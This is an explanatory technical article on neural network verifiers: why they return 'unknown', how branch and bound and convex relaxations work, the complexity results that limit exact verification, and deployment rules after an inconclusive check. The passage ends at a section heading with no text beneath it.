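# When neural network verifiers return "unknown", and what deployment rules should follow

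## What a verifier is asked and the answers it can give

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets from examples. Engineers usually check a trained network by running it on inputs whose correct answers they know and counting the mistakes. A neural network verifier is a program designed to give a stronger result. It takes a trained network, a region of possible inputs and a property that the outputs must have, and tries either to prove that the property holds on the whole region or to find an input that breaks it. Often it does neither, because it runs out of time or its method is too coarse, and it returns "unknown".

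Neural network verification grew out of formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of software and hardware. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared the tools every year since 2020. The 2026 edition ranked thirteen of them on networks ranging from small aircraft controllers with 300 neurons to an image classifier with 138 million weights. The decision whether to deploy a network with an "unknown" result depends a good deal on what the query was and why the verifier did not settle it.

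### The query

Write f for the network, a function that turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers. Write X for a set of inputs (the region) and P for a set of acceptable outputs (the property). The verifier has one question to settle:

Does f(x) lie in P for every x in X?

In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) write this as an implication, with "x is in X" as the pre-condition and "f(x) is in P" as the post-condition, the terms programmers use for ordinary software. Many tools instead search for a counterexample, an x in X for which f(x) falls outside P. VNN-LIB, the file format that the tools share, uses this form. Version 1.0 of the format had no formal semantics, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) supplied one in *VNN-LIB 2.0*: a query is satisfiable if some input makes all of its assertions true at once,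 and unsatisfiable otherwise. In the competition the assertions describe a counterexample, so "sat" in a tool's log means that the property fails and "unsat" means that it holds.

A query also has a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, define an instance as a network, a property specification and a timeout. The timeout can change the answer, since a tool that returns "unknown" after 20 seconds (the limit on one of the 2026 benchmarks) might find a proof if given an hour.

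In most queries, X and P are sets that linear inequalities can describe. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) includes this restriction in its definition of the problem, which is still hard to solve exactly. Under this restriction, a user can ask whether any change of at most 1/255 per pixel value alters the class of a particular photograph, but not whether the network recognises pedestrians, because nobody has a set of inequalities that picks out the images with a pedestrian in them.

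### Two properties

The photograph example is an instance of local robustness. An image classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. Fix one image c and a radius ε. The network is locally robust at c if every image within distance ε of c gets the same class as c:

if ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε, then argmax f(x) = argmax f(c),

where argmax picks out the highest-scoring class. A common choice of distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, which makes the region a box around c. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels the box has 3,072 dimensions. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε allows two steps up or down, the box holds up to 5^3072 different images, a number with more than 2,000 digits, so testing them one by one is hopeless. With ten classes the property comes to nine inequalities, one for each rival class whose score must stay below that of the original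 class. A counterexample needs to break only one of them.

Local robustness compares x with c, not with the true label, so a network that labels a lorry as a frog throughout the box is locally robust there.

The second property comes from aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises horizontal turns. Its developers stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing the table with neural networks of under 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used an early prototype of these networks as its case study, and the competition still includes it.

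There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 neurons in total, spread over six hidden layers. Each neuron is a ReLU, which computes max(0, z). It outputs z when z is positive (active) and zero when z is negative (inactive). Five inputs describe the encounter (the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft), and five outputs score the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

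One rule for the system is that if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice should be "strong right". To make a query of it, Katz and colleagues took f to be the network for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and zero seconds to loss of vertical separation. X is the box in which

- the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, at a bearing 0.2 to 0.4 radians to the left;
- its heading is within 0.005 radians of directly opposite;
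- the aircraft itself flies at 100 to 400 feet per second and the intruder at 0 to 400.

P is the set of outputs in which "strong right" has the lowest score. The query defines "near" and "from the left" as numeric ranges, and a proof covers only inputs within those ranges. An intruder at 410 feet is outside them and would need a separate query.

### Three verdicts

Katz and colleagues ran their verifier, Reluplex, on ten such rules, and the results include every verdict a verifier can return. For the strong-right rule, it returned "proved" after about five and a half hours. Under another rule, if the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should either repeat "weak left" or give "clear of conflict". After eleven hours, Reluplex returned "violated" with an input that breaks the rule. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan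 was to retrain the network. Reluplex timed out on a third rule, that the network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, so the verdict was "unknown". The region for that rule was enormous, covering every bearing, every heading and all distances up to 60,760 feet.

Anyone can check a "violated" verdict by running the network on the counterexample. A "proved" verdict is harder to check, and the organisers of VNN-COMP have a longer-term goal of requiring tools to supply a proof with it. Neither verdict shows whether the property was the right one to check. One of the ten rules requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Thirty-five networks violated this rule, but Katz and colleagues later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory.

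Mathematically, the property either holds on X or does not. In the formal account that Roy and colleagues give, a solver either judges the query unsatisfiable or returns an input that satisfies it. Real tools can also return "unknown" because they have finite time and memory and do not support every query.

### Events that tools report as unknown

Very different events can lead to this verdict. The competition gives a timeout, a runtime error and an "unknown" the same score of zero.

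The simplest reason for an "unknown" is a timeout. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2026 paper on finding the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour, is typical. It allows each query 45 seconds in the verifier's main search phase and records the outcome as unknown if the search doesn't finish in that time.

A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers, which check C code rather than network files, on 912 small programs with neural network components. Each run was limited to 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory. One of the verifiers, ESBMC, timed out on 539 programs and ran out of memory on 211.

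Sometimes a tool returns "unknown" because it cannot process the query at all, and this result does not indicate how difficult the query is. Agate, a newcomer to the 2026 competition, did not support operations whose output shape depends on the input. SobolBox, another entrant, returns "unknown" for any network with an effective input dimension above 21,201, because its sampling sequence stops there. Under VNN-LIB 2.0, a tool can report in advance which kinds of query it does not accept, such as those involving several networks.

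The remaining event, a loose bound, arises because most verifiers compute a range that is guaranteed to contain all of a network's outputs but is larger than the exact range. If this larger range lies inside P, the property holds. If it extends outside P, the exact range may still lie inside, so the result is inconclusive. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier in the 2026 competition, stops at this point and returns "unknown". More elaborate tools keep refining the range, and the loose bound then appears in the log as a timeout. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) tested verifiers on networks constructed to be robust and found that the verifiers slow down or time out as the bounds get looser.

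The labels don't reliably show which event occurred, so finding the reason requires reading the logs. In Manino and colleagues' experiment, CBMC produced an error code where other tools would report a timeout, while 2LS returned "unknown" on 894 of the 912 programs and reported only four timeouts.

### Sound, complete and incomplete

A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" when a counterexample exists. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. SobolBox is not sound. It estimates the range of the outputs by sampling and optimisation, so its estimate lies inside the true range and can miss a violation at the edge. Its developer describes the resulting proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". A sound algorithm can also have an unsound implementation. Katz and colleagues proved their algorithm sound in exact arithmetic, but their implementation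 used floating-point numbers, which round, and they state that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

A complete verifier would settle every query of its class if it had unlimited time and memory. The Reluplex algorithm is complete for ReLU networks with linear properties. Fixing each neuron as active or inactive turns the network into a linear function, for which linear programming gives an exact answer, and checking every combination of neuron states covers every input. But 300 neurons have 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90, so in practice a complete verifier can still run out of time or memory and return "unknown".

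An incomplete verifier can return "unknown" on a true property however long it runs. SuperSimple is incomplete because it computes bounds by two methods in succession and has no other method if neither suffices. The distinction between complete and incomplete verifiers is probably the most useful one for someone reading a verdict. More time or a faster machine may produce an answer after a complete verifier times out, but the user may need a different method after an incomplete one returns "unknown".

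### A worked example

A function with one input and two ReLU neurons is enough to show how a true property ends up as unknown. Let

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x, for x between −1 and 1,

and let the property be g(x) ≤ 0.25. When x is positive, the first term equals x, the second is zero, and the last takes x away again. When x is negative, the first term is zero and −ReLU(−x) equals x, which the last term again removes. So g is 0 everywhere and the property holds with room to spare. A verifier can establish this only if its method keeps track of the cancellation.

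Interval arithmetic cannot prove that ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x never exceeds 0.25 for x in [−1, 1], even though the expression is always 0. It keeps only the lowest and highest values of each quantity. Here ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], −ReLU(−x) in [−1, 0] and −x in [−1, 1], so adding the highest values gives an upper bound of 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. This bound is too high because the first 1 requires x = 1 and the second requires x = −1. Since 2 exceeds 0.25, the bound doesn't prove the property, and since no counterexample exists, the result is "unknown".

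The triangle relaxation keeps more. It applies to unstable neurons, those whose input z can be positive or negative within the region. On a graph, such a neuron's output is flat up to zero and then rises. The relaxation replaces this bent line with the smallest triangle that contains it. If z runs from l (negative) to u (positive), the output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

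Both neurons in g have l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper edge of the triangle is (z + 1)/2. Call their outputs a and b. The verifier computes the largest value of a − b − x that the triangles allow. To do this, it sets a to its upper bound, (x + 1)/2, and b to its lower bound, max(0, −x). For x ≥ 0 this gives (x + 1)/2 − 0 − x = (1 − x)/2. For x ≤ 0 it gives (x + 1)/2 + x − x = (x + 1)/2. Both expressions are largest at x = 0, where they equal 0.5.

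This bound is four times tighter than the interval bound but still above 0.25, so the result is "unknown" again. The peak is at the triangle's point x = 0, a = 0.5, but the real neuron outputs 0 at x = 0. Since g(0) = 0, x = 0 is not a counterexample.

Suppose the verifier now splits the region at zero. On [0, 1] the first neuron is always active and the second always inactive. Neither is unstable any more, so the triangles shrink to lines and the bound is x − 0 − x = 0. On [−1, 0] the bound is 0 − (−x) − x = 0. Both bounds are below 0.25 and the two halves cover the region, so the verifier returns "proved".

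| Method | Pieces of the region | Upper bound on g in each piece | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | 2 | unknown |
| Triangle relaxation | 1 | 0.5 | unknown |
| Triangle relaxation | 2 | 0 | proved |
| Interval arithmetic | 2 | 1 | unknown |
| Interval arithmetic | 8 | 0.25 | proved |

The last two rows show that splitting also lets interval arithmetic prove the property, but it takes more splits. Its upper bound for g on any interval from p to q is q − p, the width of the interval, so the halving has to continue until each piece is 0.25 wide. If the property were g(x) ≤ 0, which is also true, interval arithmetic could never prove it by halving, because every piece has a positive width and so a positive upper bound. The triangle relaxation would still need only two pieces.

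### How a modern verifier runs

The procedure in the example is branch and bound. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) recast the leading verification methods of its time as special cases of it, and Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, developed a family of algorithms on that basis. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026 still work this way, with the bounds computed on graphics processors. In outline:

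1. Attack. Search for a counterexample by cheap means. A common one is projected gradient descent, which moves an input step by step in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation and pulls it back whenever it leaves X. If the search succeeds, return "violated".
2. Bound. Compute a relaxation over the whole region. If every output it allows lies in P, return "proved".
3. Split. Otherwise divide the query into two cases, either by cutting the range of one input or by treating one unstable neuron as active in the first case and inactive in the second.
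4. Repeat. Bound each case, discard those that now have a proof, and split the others again. When no cases remain, return "proved". If a counterexample turns up on the way, return "violated". If the time limit comes first, return "unknown".

The attack comes first because a single bad input settles the query and may be quick to find. A failed attack doesn't prove that there are no bad inputs, and on g the attack would fail however long it ran. SuperSimple performs only the first two steps. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first searches for counterexamples, then tries progressively tighter methods, ending with exact analysis where possible, until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

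Splitting is useful because one split can fix the state of many neurons at once, as the cut at zero did for both neurons in g, so the verifier often doesn't have to split on every neuron. On ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 percent of the neurons tightened the bounds enough to fix the state of the rest. Their proof of the strong-right rule took 58,914 splits, nested at most 46 deep. If the bounds stay loose after a split, though, the verifier has two open cases instead of one, and the list of open cases can keep growing until the time limit.

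When a verifier returns "unknown", whoever decides on deployment might follow one of three rules. Under default deny, an unknown counts as a failed check and the network is not deployed. A more permissive rule allows deployment with a runtime monitor, a component that watches the network in operation and switches to a fallback when it detects a specified condition. The third rule accepts statistical evidence in place of a proof, typically from many random inputs. Such evidence can support the claim that failures are rare, but not that there are none.

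## Why exact verification can run out of time

Branch and bound may have to split a query on every unstable neuron, and each split can double the number of open cases. Better bounds and faster hardware postpone this growth, but nobody has found a complete verifier that avoids it on every query. Complexity theory, the study of how the work to solve a problem grows with its size, gives strong reasons to think no such verifier exists.

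### Counting the cases

There are up to 2^k ways to label k unstable neurons as active or inactive. For k = 30, that is up to 1,073,741,824 cases. Each case is a linear program, a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A computer that solved one every millisecond would need about twelve days to solve them all, and about 35 years for k = 40. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more unstable neurons in the same time.

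The true number of cases can be much smaller than 2^k, because some combinations never occur. In the earlier example g, the neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) have four combinations, but "both active" and "both inactive" are possible only at x = 0. The number of cases also depends on the number of inputs. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches along a flat surface in the input space, and 30 such surfaces cut a region with five inputs, like those of ACAS Xu, into at most 174,437 pieces. In the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image, 30 surfaces can produce all 2^30 combinations.

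### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems by how the solving time grows with the length of the input. For verification, the input is the file that describes the network, the region and the property. A problem belongs to the class P (unrelated to the property P of a query) if some algorithm always answers in polynomial time, meaning the time never exceeds a fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube. Linear programming is in P. Trying 2^k cases does not take polynomial time, because 2^k eventually outgrows every fixed power of k.

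A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding the certificate may be far harder than checking it. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to each variable makes every clause in a list true. A typical clause is "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃". With 100 variables there are 2^100 possible assignments, but checking that a given one satisfies every clause takes only a moment.

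The class coNP is defined like NP, except that every "no" answer, rather than every "yes" answer, has a short certificate. The question "Is this formula false under every assignment?" is in coNP because one satisfying assignment proves that the answer is "no". If the formula has 100 variables, a "yes" answer covers all 2^100 assignments, and nobody knows a kind of certificate for such answers that is always short.

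A problem in NP is NP-complete if an algorithm can translate every other NP problem into it in polynomial time. 3-SAT is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of NP, so P would equal NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ.

Deciding whether some input in a region violates a property is the reachability problem, which is NP-complete for ReLU networks with linear properties. Deciding whether the property holds on the whole region is the complement of that problem, so it is coNP-complete.

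A tool can prove a "violated" result with a counterexample, which is short. If NP and coNP differ, as most researchers also believe, no proof format gives short proofs for all true properties. For some queries, the proofs that the VNN-COMP organisers hope to require must then grow faster than any fixed power of the query's size.

### Why reachability is in NP

Katz and colleagues stated the NP-completeness result in their 2017 paper on Reluplex. They used a counterexample as the certificate and checked it by running the network on that input and looking at the output. Sälzer and Lange found a gap in this argument. The input is a list of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, and Katz and colleagues had not limited the certificate's length.

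The repaired proof uses the on/off pattern of the neurons as the certificate:

1. Guess one bit for each ReLU, 1 for active and 0 for inactive.
2. For an active neuron, set the output equal to the input and require the input to be at least zero. For an inactive one, set the output to zero and require the input to be at most zero.
3. Add the inequalities for the region and for an output that breaks the property. Everything is now linear.
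4. Solve the resulting linear program. Any solution contains a counterexample.

"Guess" means that the algorithm is given the right pattern, whereas a real verifier has to search for it. To check whether g can exceed 0.25, a verifier could try the pattern "first neuron active, second inactive". This pattern forces x ≥ 0 and g = x − 0 − x = 0, so the linear program has no solution with g > 0.25. The other three patterns have no solution either, which proves the property, though a single pattern with a solution would have been enough to refute it.

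*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), a longer version of the paper, establishes the bound that Katz and colleagues lacked by showing that whenever a counterexample exists, at least one is short enough to serve as a certificate. It also extends the result from ReLU to every activation function made of finitely many straight pieces. If the number of ReLUs in a class of networks has a fixed limit, trying every pattern of active and inactive ReLUs takes polynomial time. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of ReLUs, and in practice from the number of unstable ones, because a neuron already known to be active or inactive needs no guess.

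### Turning a formula into a network

Membership in NP limits how hard reachability can be. Katz and colleagues set out to prove that it is also as hard as anything in NP by translating 3-SAT formulas into verification queries. They used small groups of neurons that compute "not", "or" and "and" on inputs of 0 and 1. Because network inputs can also take values in between, they added a component meant to reject any value not close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that this component accepts every value from 0 to 1, including 0.5. Their replacement uses two ReLUs to compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues fixed this part of the proof in their extended version. The original proof had errors in both halves, but the theorem is correct.

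Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a translation that needs no such component. It uses four ReLUs for each clause, all in one hidden layer. For the clause "X₁ or X₂ or X₃", with each input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), they compute

c(x) = ⅔ · [ReLU(x₁ − ½) + ReLU(x₂ − ½) + ReLU(x₃ − ½)] − ReLU((x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 − ⅓).

Where the clause contains "not X₁", 1 − x₁ takes the place of x₁. Four inputs show how the formula behaves:

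| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | First three neurons, times ⅔ | Fourth neuron | c(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

A true clause adds 1/3 whether one, two or three of its parts are true, and a false clause adds nothing. The fourth neuron removes the surplus from any extra true parts. Without it, a clause with three true parts would add 1 and could make up for two false clauses elsewhere. The last row shows an input set to neither true nor false, which scores worse than a false clause.

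Now let the network's output G be the sum of these terms over all m clauses of a formula. Soltanalian proves that, over all inputs between 0 and 1,

max G = (m − unsat)/3,

where unsat is the smallest number of clauses that any true/false assignment leaves false. At inputs of exactly 0 and 1 this follows from the table, since each true clause adds 1/3.

The harder part is to show that inputs between 0 and 1 never give a higher G than inputs of exactly 0 or 1. Suppose an input x₁ is at distance δ from the nearer of 0 and 1. Relative to the maximum of m/3, this lowers G by δ/3 for every place where X₁ appears in the formula. Such inputs can raise G only through clauses that would be false after rounding, and each of those clauses adds at most a third of the sum of its three parts' distances. The total increase never exceeds the total decrease, so rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers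 G.

G reaches m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and never exceeds (m − 1)/3 otherwise. The threshold in the property "G ≤ m/3 − 1/6" is halfway between these two values, so the property holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Proving the property proves that no assignment satisfies the formula, and rounding a counterexample gives an assignment that does.

A small case, which Soltanalian also used in experiments, has three variables and eight clauses, one for each combination of negated and unnegated variables. Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the maximum of G is 7/3. Replacing the clause that is false at (0, 0, 0) with another clause makes the formula satisfiable and raises the maximum to 8/3. The networks for both formulas have 32 ReLUs, all unstable, and the query for each is whether G ≤ 2.5. The correct verdict is "proved" for the first network and "violated"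 for the second.

A 3-SAT problem can be translated into a neural network verification problem in polynomial time, so if a complete verifier always finished in polynomial time, it would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

### Restrictions that don't help

Exact verification can be hard even for networks that are not unusually large or complicated. Sälzer and Lange showed that it is hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output when the inputs range over the unit box. They also showed that it stays hard for deeper networks that use only three different weights: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

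Verification remains hard in the worst case even when the input region is small. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that it is coNP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in coNP) for networks with one hidden layer and one output, on any region that contains a ball, however small. Their networks have no constant terms, so multiplying the input by 0.001 multiplies the output by 0.001 and leaves its sign unchanged. If the output is positive anywhere, it is therefore positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin, and shifting the network so that the origin moves to the ball's center puts such a point inside the ball. In a local robustness query, shrinking ε may help on a particular network by making neurons stable, but it gives no guarantee in the worst case.

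Narrow networks can also be hard to verify. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, November 2026) showed that reachability is NP-complete for networks with at most four neurons in each layer. These networks have only four inputs but many layers, so a deep network can be hard to verify even when it has few inputs. Verification takes polynomial time with one neuron per layer, and its complexity with two is an open question.

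Researchers also hoped that hard-to-verify networks depend on exact coincidences among their weights, which a little noise would destroy. The standard way to test such ideas is smoothed analysis, in which an adversary chooses a problem, random noise slightly changes its numbers, and the theorist studies the average running time over the noise. It explained why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice even though its worst cases are very slow.

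Soltanalian showed that noise gives no such guarantee for ReLU verification. The theorem uses noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11 (about 0.0005) on weights between −1 and 1. The proof starts from the known result that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. In the corresponding networks, the maximum of G is either m/3 or at most 3m/10, so a threshold of 19m/60 leaves a margin of at least m/60 on each side. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at this noise level the chance that it exceeds the margin and changes the correct verdict is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04 percent for the formulas in the proof.

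Hard instances need a wide margin to withstand noise. Soltanalian used a bound that guarantees an unchanged verdict to compare two groups of networks. The number of unavoidable false clauses grew with the formula in the first group and stayed at one in the second. As the networks grew from one block of eight clauses to 128 blocks, the noise level at which the guarantee held half the time stayed near 0.0011 in the first group but fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 in the second. So noise may well destroy some hard instances, but not all of them.

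### Questions beyond NP and coNP

All of these results concern a fixed network and a property that linear inequalities describe. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, classified a wider set of questions about ReLU networks. The difficulty depends on what the question ranges over:

| Question | Ranges over | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Does some input break the property? | some input | NP-complete |
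| Does the property hold on the whole region? | all inputs | coNP-complete |
| Does raising one input never lower the output? | all pairs of inputs | coNP-complete |
| Does some trigger force one class on every image? | some trigger, all images | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Can some weights within tolerance, with some input, break the property? | some weights, some input | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Does the property hold for all weights within tolerance? | all weights, all inputs | ∀ℝ-complete |

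An attacker who controls the training data can plant a backdoor by teaching a network to assign a chosen class to every image that carries a certain patch of pixels, called a trigger. Detecting a backdoor exactly requires deciding whether some patch works on all images. Σ₂ᴾ is the class of problems of this form, where we must decide whether something exists that works in every case. It is one level above NP and coNP in the polynomial hierarchy.

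A verifier can check one candidate patch with one query, but a patch of nine greyscale pixels with 256 levels each has about 5 × 10^21 candidates. Wurm's result implies that no method can always replace this search with a polynomial number of verification queries, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most theorists consider unlikely. Exact backdoor detection would therefore remain hard even if the verifier answered every query instantly. The completeness result assumes that each pixel of the patch takes one of finitely many values. If the values can be any real numbers, the problem is still in Σ₂ᴾ, but whether it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete is an open question.

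The last two rows concern hardware. Analog chips store weights imprecisely, and radiation or a deliberate attack can change weights in memory. In an ordinary query the weights are constants, so each fixed on/off pattern gives linear equations. If the weights are also unknown, the equations contain products of unknowns and become polynomial. ∃ℝ is the class of problems that can be reduced in polynomial time to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP, but nobody knows whether it is larger.

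Wurm proved ∃ℝ-completeness even for networks without ReLUs, for which the standard verification problems are in P. Tightening the tolerance as the network grows doesn't remove the difficulty. The proof needs some weights to appear in two places in the network, as they do in convolutional layers, and the case without sharing is open. Engineers therefore can't simply add the weights as extra variables to a verifier that expects linear constraints.

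A separate problem is that real networks run in arithmetic with a limited number of bits, and the resulting rounding also causes wrong verdicts. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proved that verifying such networks is PSPACE-hard when the property can refer to individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes, and it includes all the classes in the table.

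Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, argue that the richer language for properties, rather than limited precision, makes verification harder. They also show that if the network's weights are already stored in the fixed number format in which it will run, verification is NP-complete for both linear and bit-level properties, the same class as without limited precision. The PSPACE-hardness applies when the query supplies the network and the number format separately, so that a very short file can specify a very large number of bits.

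### Undecidable cases

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time. Verifying a ReLU network that runs once on each input is decidable because its neurons have a finite number of on/off patterns. Verification can be undecidable when a network's output becomes its next input and the query sets no limit on the number of rounds.

Bournez and colleagues showed that a network with four neurons per layer can then imitate any computer program. It stores the program's memory in the digits of its inputs, written in base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3, and each round carries out part of a program step. Determining whether the outputs ever enter a given set is therefore as hard as determining whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936. The construction requires numbers with unlimited digits, so it doesn't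 apply to a physical chip with finite memory. The problem also becomes decidable if the number of rounds is limited, as when an analyst checks a controller over 50 control steps.

For networks that use smooth functions such as tanh or the sigmoid, it is not known whether exact verification is decidable. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that it is decidable if and only if the same is true of a problem about equations with the exponential function, which Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Bournez and colleagues still say the answer depends on contested hypotheses. If the query allows a small error in the output, the problem becomes NP-complete, even with six neurons per layer.

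### Worst cases and trained networks

All claims that verification must be slow depend on unproved assumptions, the most basic being that P ≠ NP. Whether P ≠ NP still appears to be an open question as of December 2026. Soltanalian's paper of July and Wurm's of September both state their conclusions conditionally and cite no proof in either direction. Soltanalian's paper makes the slightly stronger assumption that even randomised algorithms with a small chance of error can't solve all NP problems in polynomial time.

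If P = NP, a polynomial-time complete verifier would exist, although the exponent might be too large for practical use. P ≠ NP would rule out polynomial time but would not show that the work has to grow as fast as 2^k. Exponential growth follows from a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Since Soltanalian's translation needs only four ReLUs per clause, verification would then take exponential time too.

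The results are also about worst cases. They show that any complete verifier will be slow on some networks, but the networks in the proofs are built to encode logic formulas, not trained on data. Soltanalian states that the theorem doesn't predict running times on trained networks, and Bournez and colleagues say their analysis doesn't by itself explain how verifiers behave on such networks. By comparison, 3-SAT is NP-complete, yet chip designers routinely use SAT solvers on formulas with very large numbers of clauses, because those formulas have structure that the solvers can exploit.

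Trained networks may also have structure that makes verification easier. Reluplex, for example, proved the strong-right rule with far fewer splits than there are on/off patterns. Soltanalian lists several conditions under which fast algorithms remain possible, including a small number of unstable neurons and margins that come from training. A timeout on a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the query is inherently hard. The tool may have split on the wrong neurons or used loose bounds, and another tool might settle the same query in seconds.

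## Why fast verifiers can fail at any time budget

An incomplete verifier can return "unknown" long before its time limit, because its relaxation contains outputs that the network cannot produce. Repeating the calculation gives the same bound, so more time helps only if the verifier uses it to split the region or tighten the relaxation.

Whether the error matters depends on the property's margin, which is the distance between the network's worst true output and the limit in the property. The function g in the earlier example is always 0. Its triangle bound of 0.5 proves g(x) ≤ 0.6 but is too loose to prove g(x) ≤ 0.25.

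### The barrier for neurons taken one at a time

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that most of the many fast verifiers published by then belong to one family. Each replaces every activation function separately with a convex set, meaning a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. For a ReLU, the smallest such set that contains the function's graph is a triangle, so no method in the family can give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation solved to optimality, a limit called the convex relaxation barrier.

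The fast methods took shortcuts and did not reach the barrier, so better algorithms might still have settled most queries. Salman and colleagues tested this by computing the optimal triangle bounds, solving linear programs for the lowest and highest input of every neuron. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. The table gives results for three handwritten-digit classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact solver had an hour per query. "Violated" includes images that the network misclassifies without any change.

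| Training | ε | Violated | Proved, exact solver | Proved, optimal triangle | Proved, fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 51.3% | 34.3% | 24.2% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3% | 65.6% | 38.4% | 28.7% |
| For verifiability | 0.1 | 14.5% | 85.6% | 82.8% | 81.7% |

Both kinds of unknown appear in the first row. The exact solver ran out of time on about 28 percent of the images, and a longer limit might have settled those. But it proved robustness for 17 percent more of the images than the optimal triangle relaxation did. At least that share of the images is robust, but a triangle-based method could not prove it without splitting, however long it ran.

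### How the error grows with depth

Salman and colleagues list several sources of looseness. Every unstable neuron adds some error, and loose bounds in early layers make the bounds in later layers looser still. A network that computes the maximum of its inputs shows the effect. For two inputs between 0 and 1,

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and the true upper limit is 1. The neuron's input runs from −1 to 1, so the triangle allows an output of up to (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding x₂ gives (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1.

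For a third input, the network repeats the step with the previous result m, computing x₃ + ReLU(m − x₃). The true m never exceeds 1, but the verifier's upper bound on it is 1.5. The verifier therefore uses a range of −1 to 1.5 for the neuron's input, which makes the triangle larger, and the upper bound on the output becomes 0.4x₃ + 0.6m + 0.6. This reaches 1.9 at x₃ = 1 and m = 1.5. In general, a bound of U at one step becomes U + 1/(U + 1) at the next.

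| Number of inputs | True maximum | Triangle bound | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.90 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.24 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.55 | 5 |

The property "the output never exceeds 1.7" is true in every row. The triangle relaxation proves it for two inputs but returns "unknown" for three or more. Each added input raises the bound by less than the previous one did, but the bound never levels off.

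### Keeping track of a neuron's inputs

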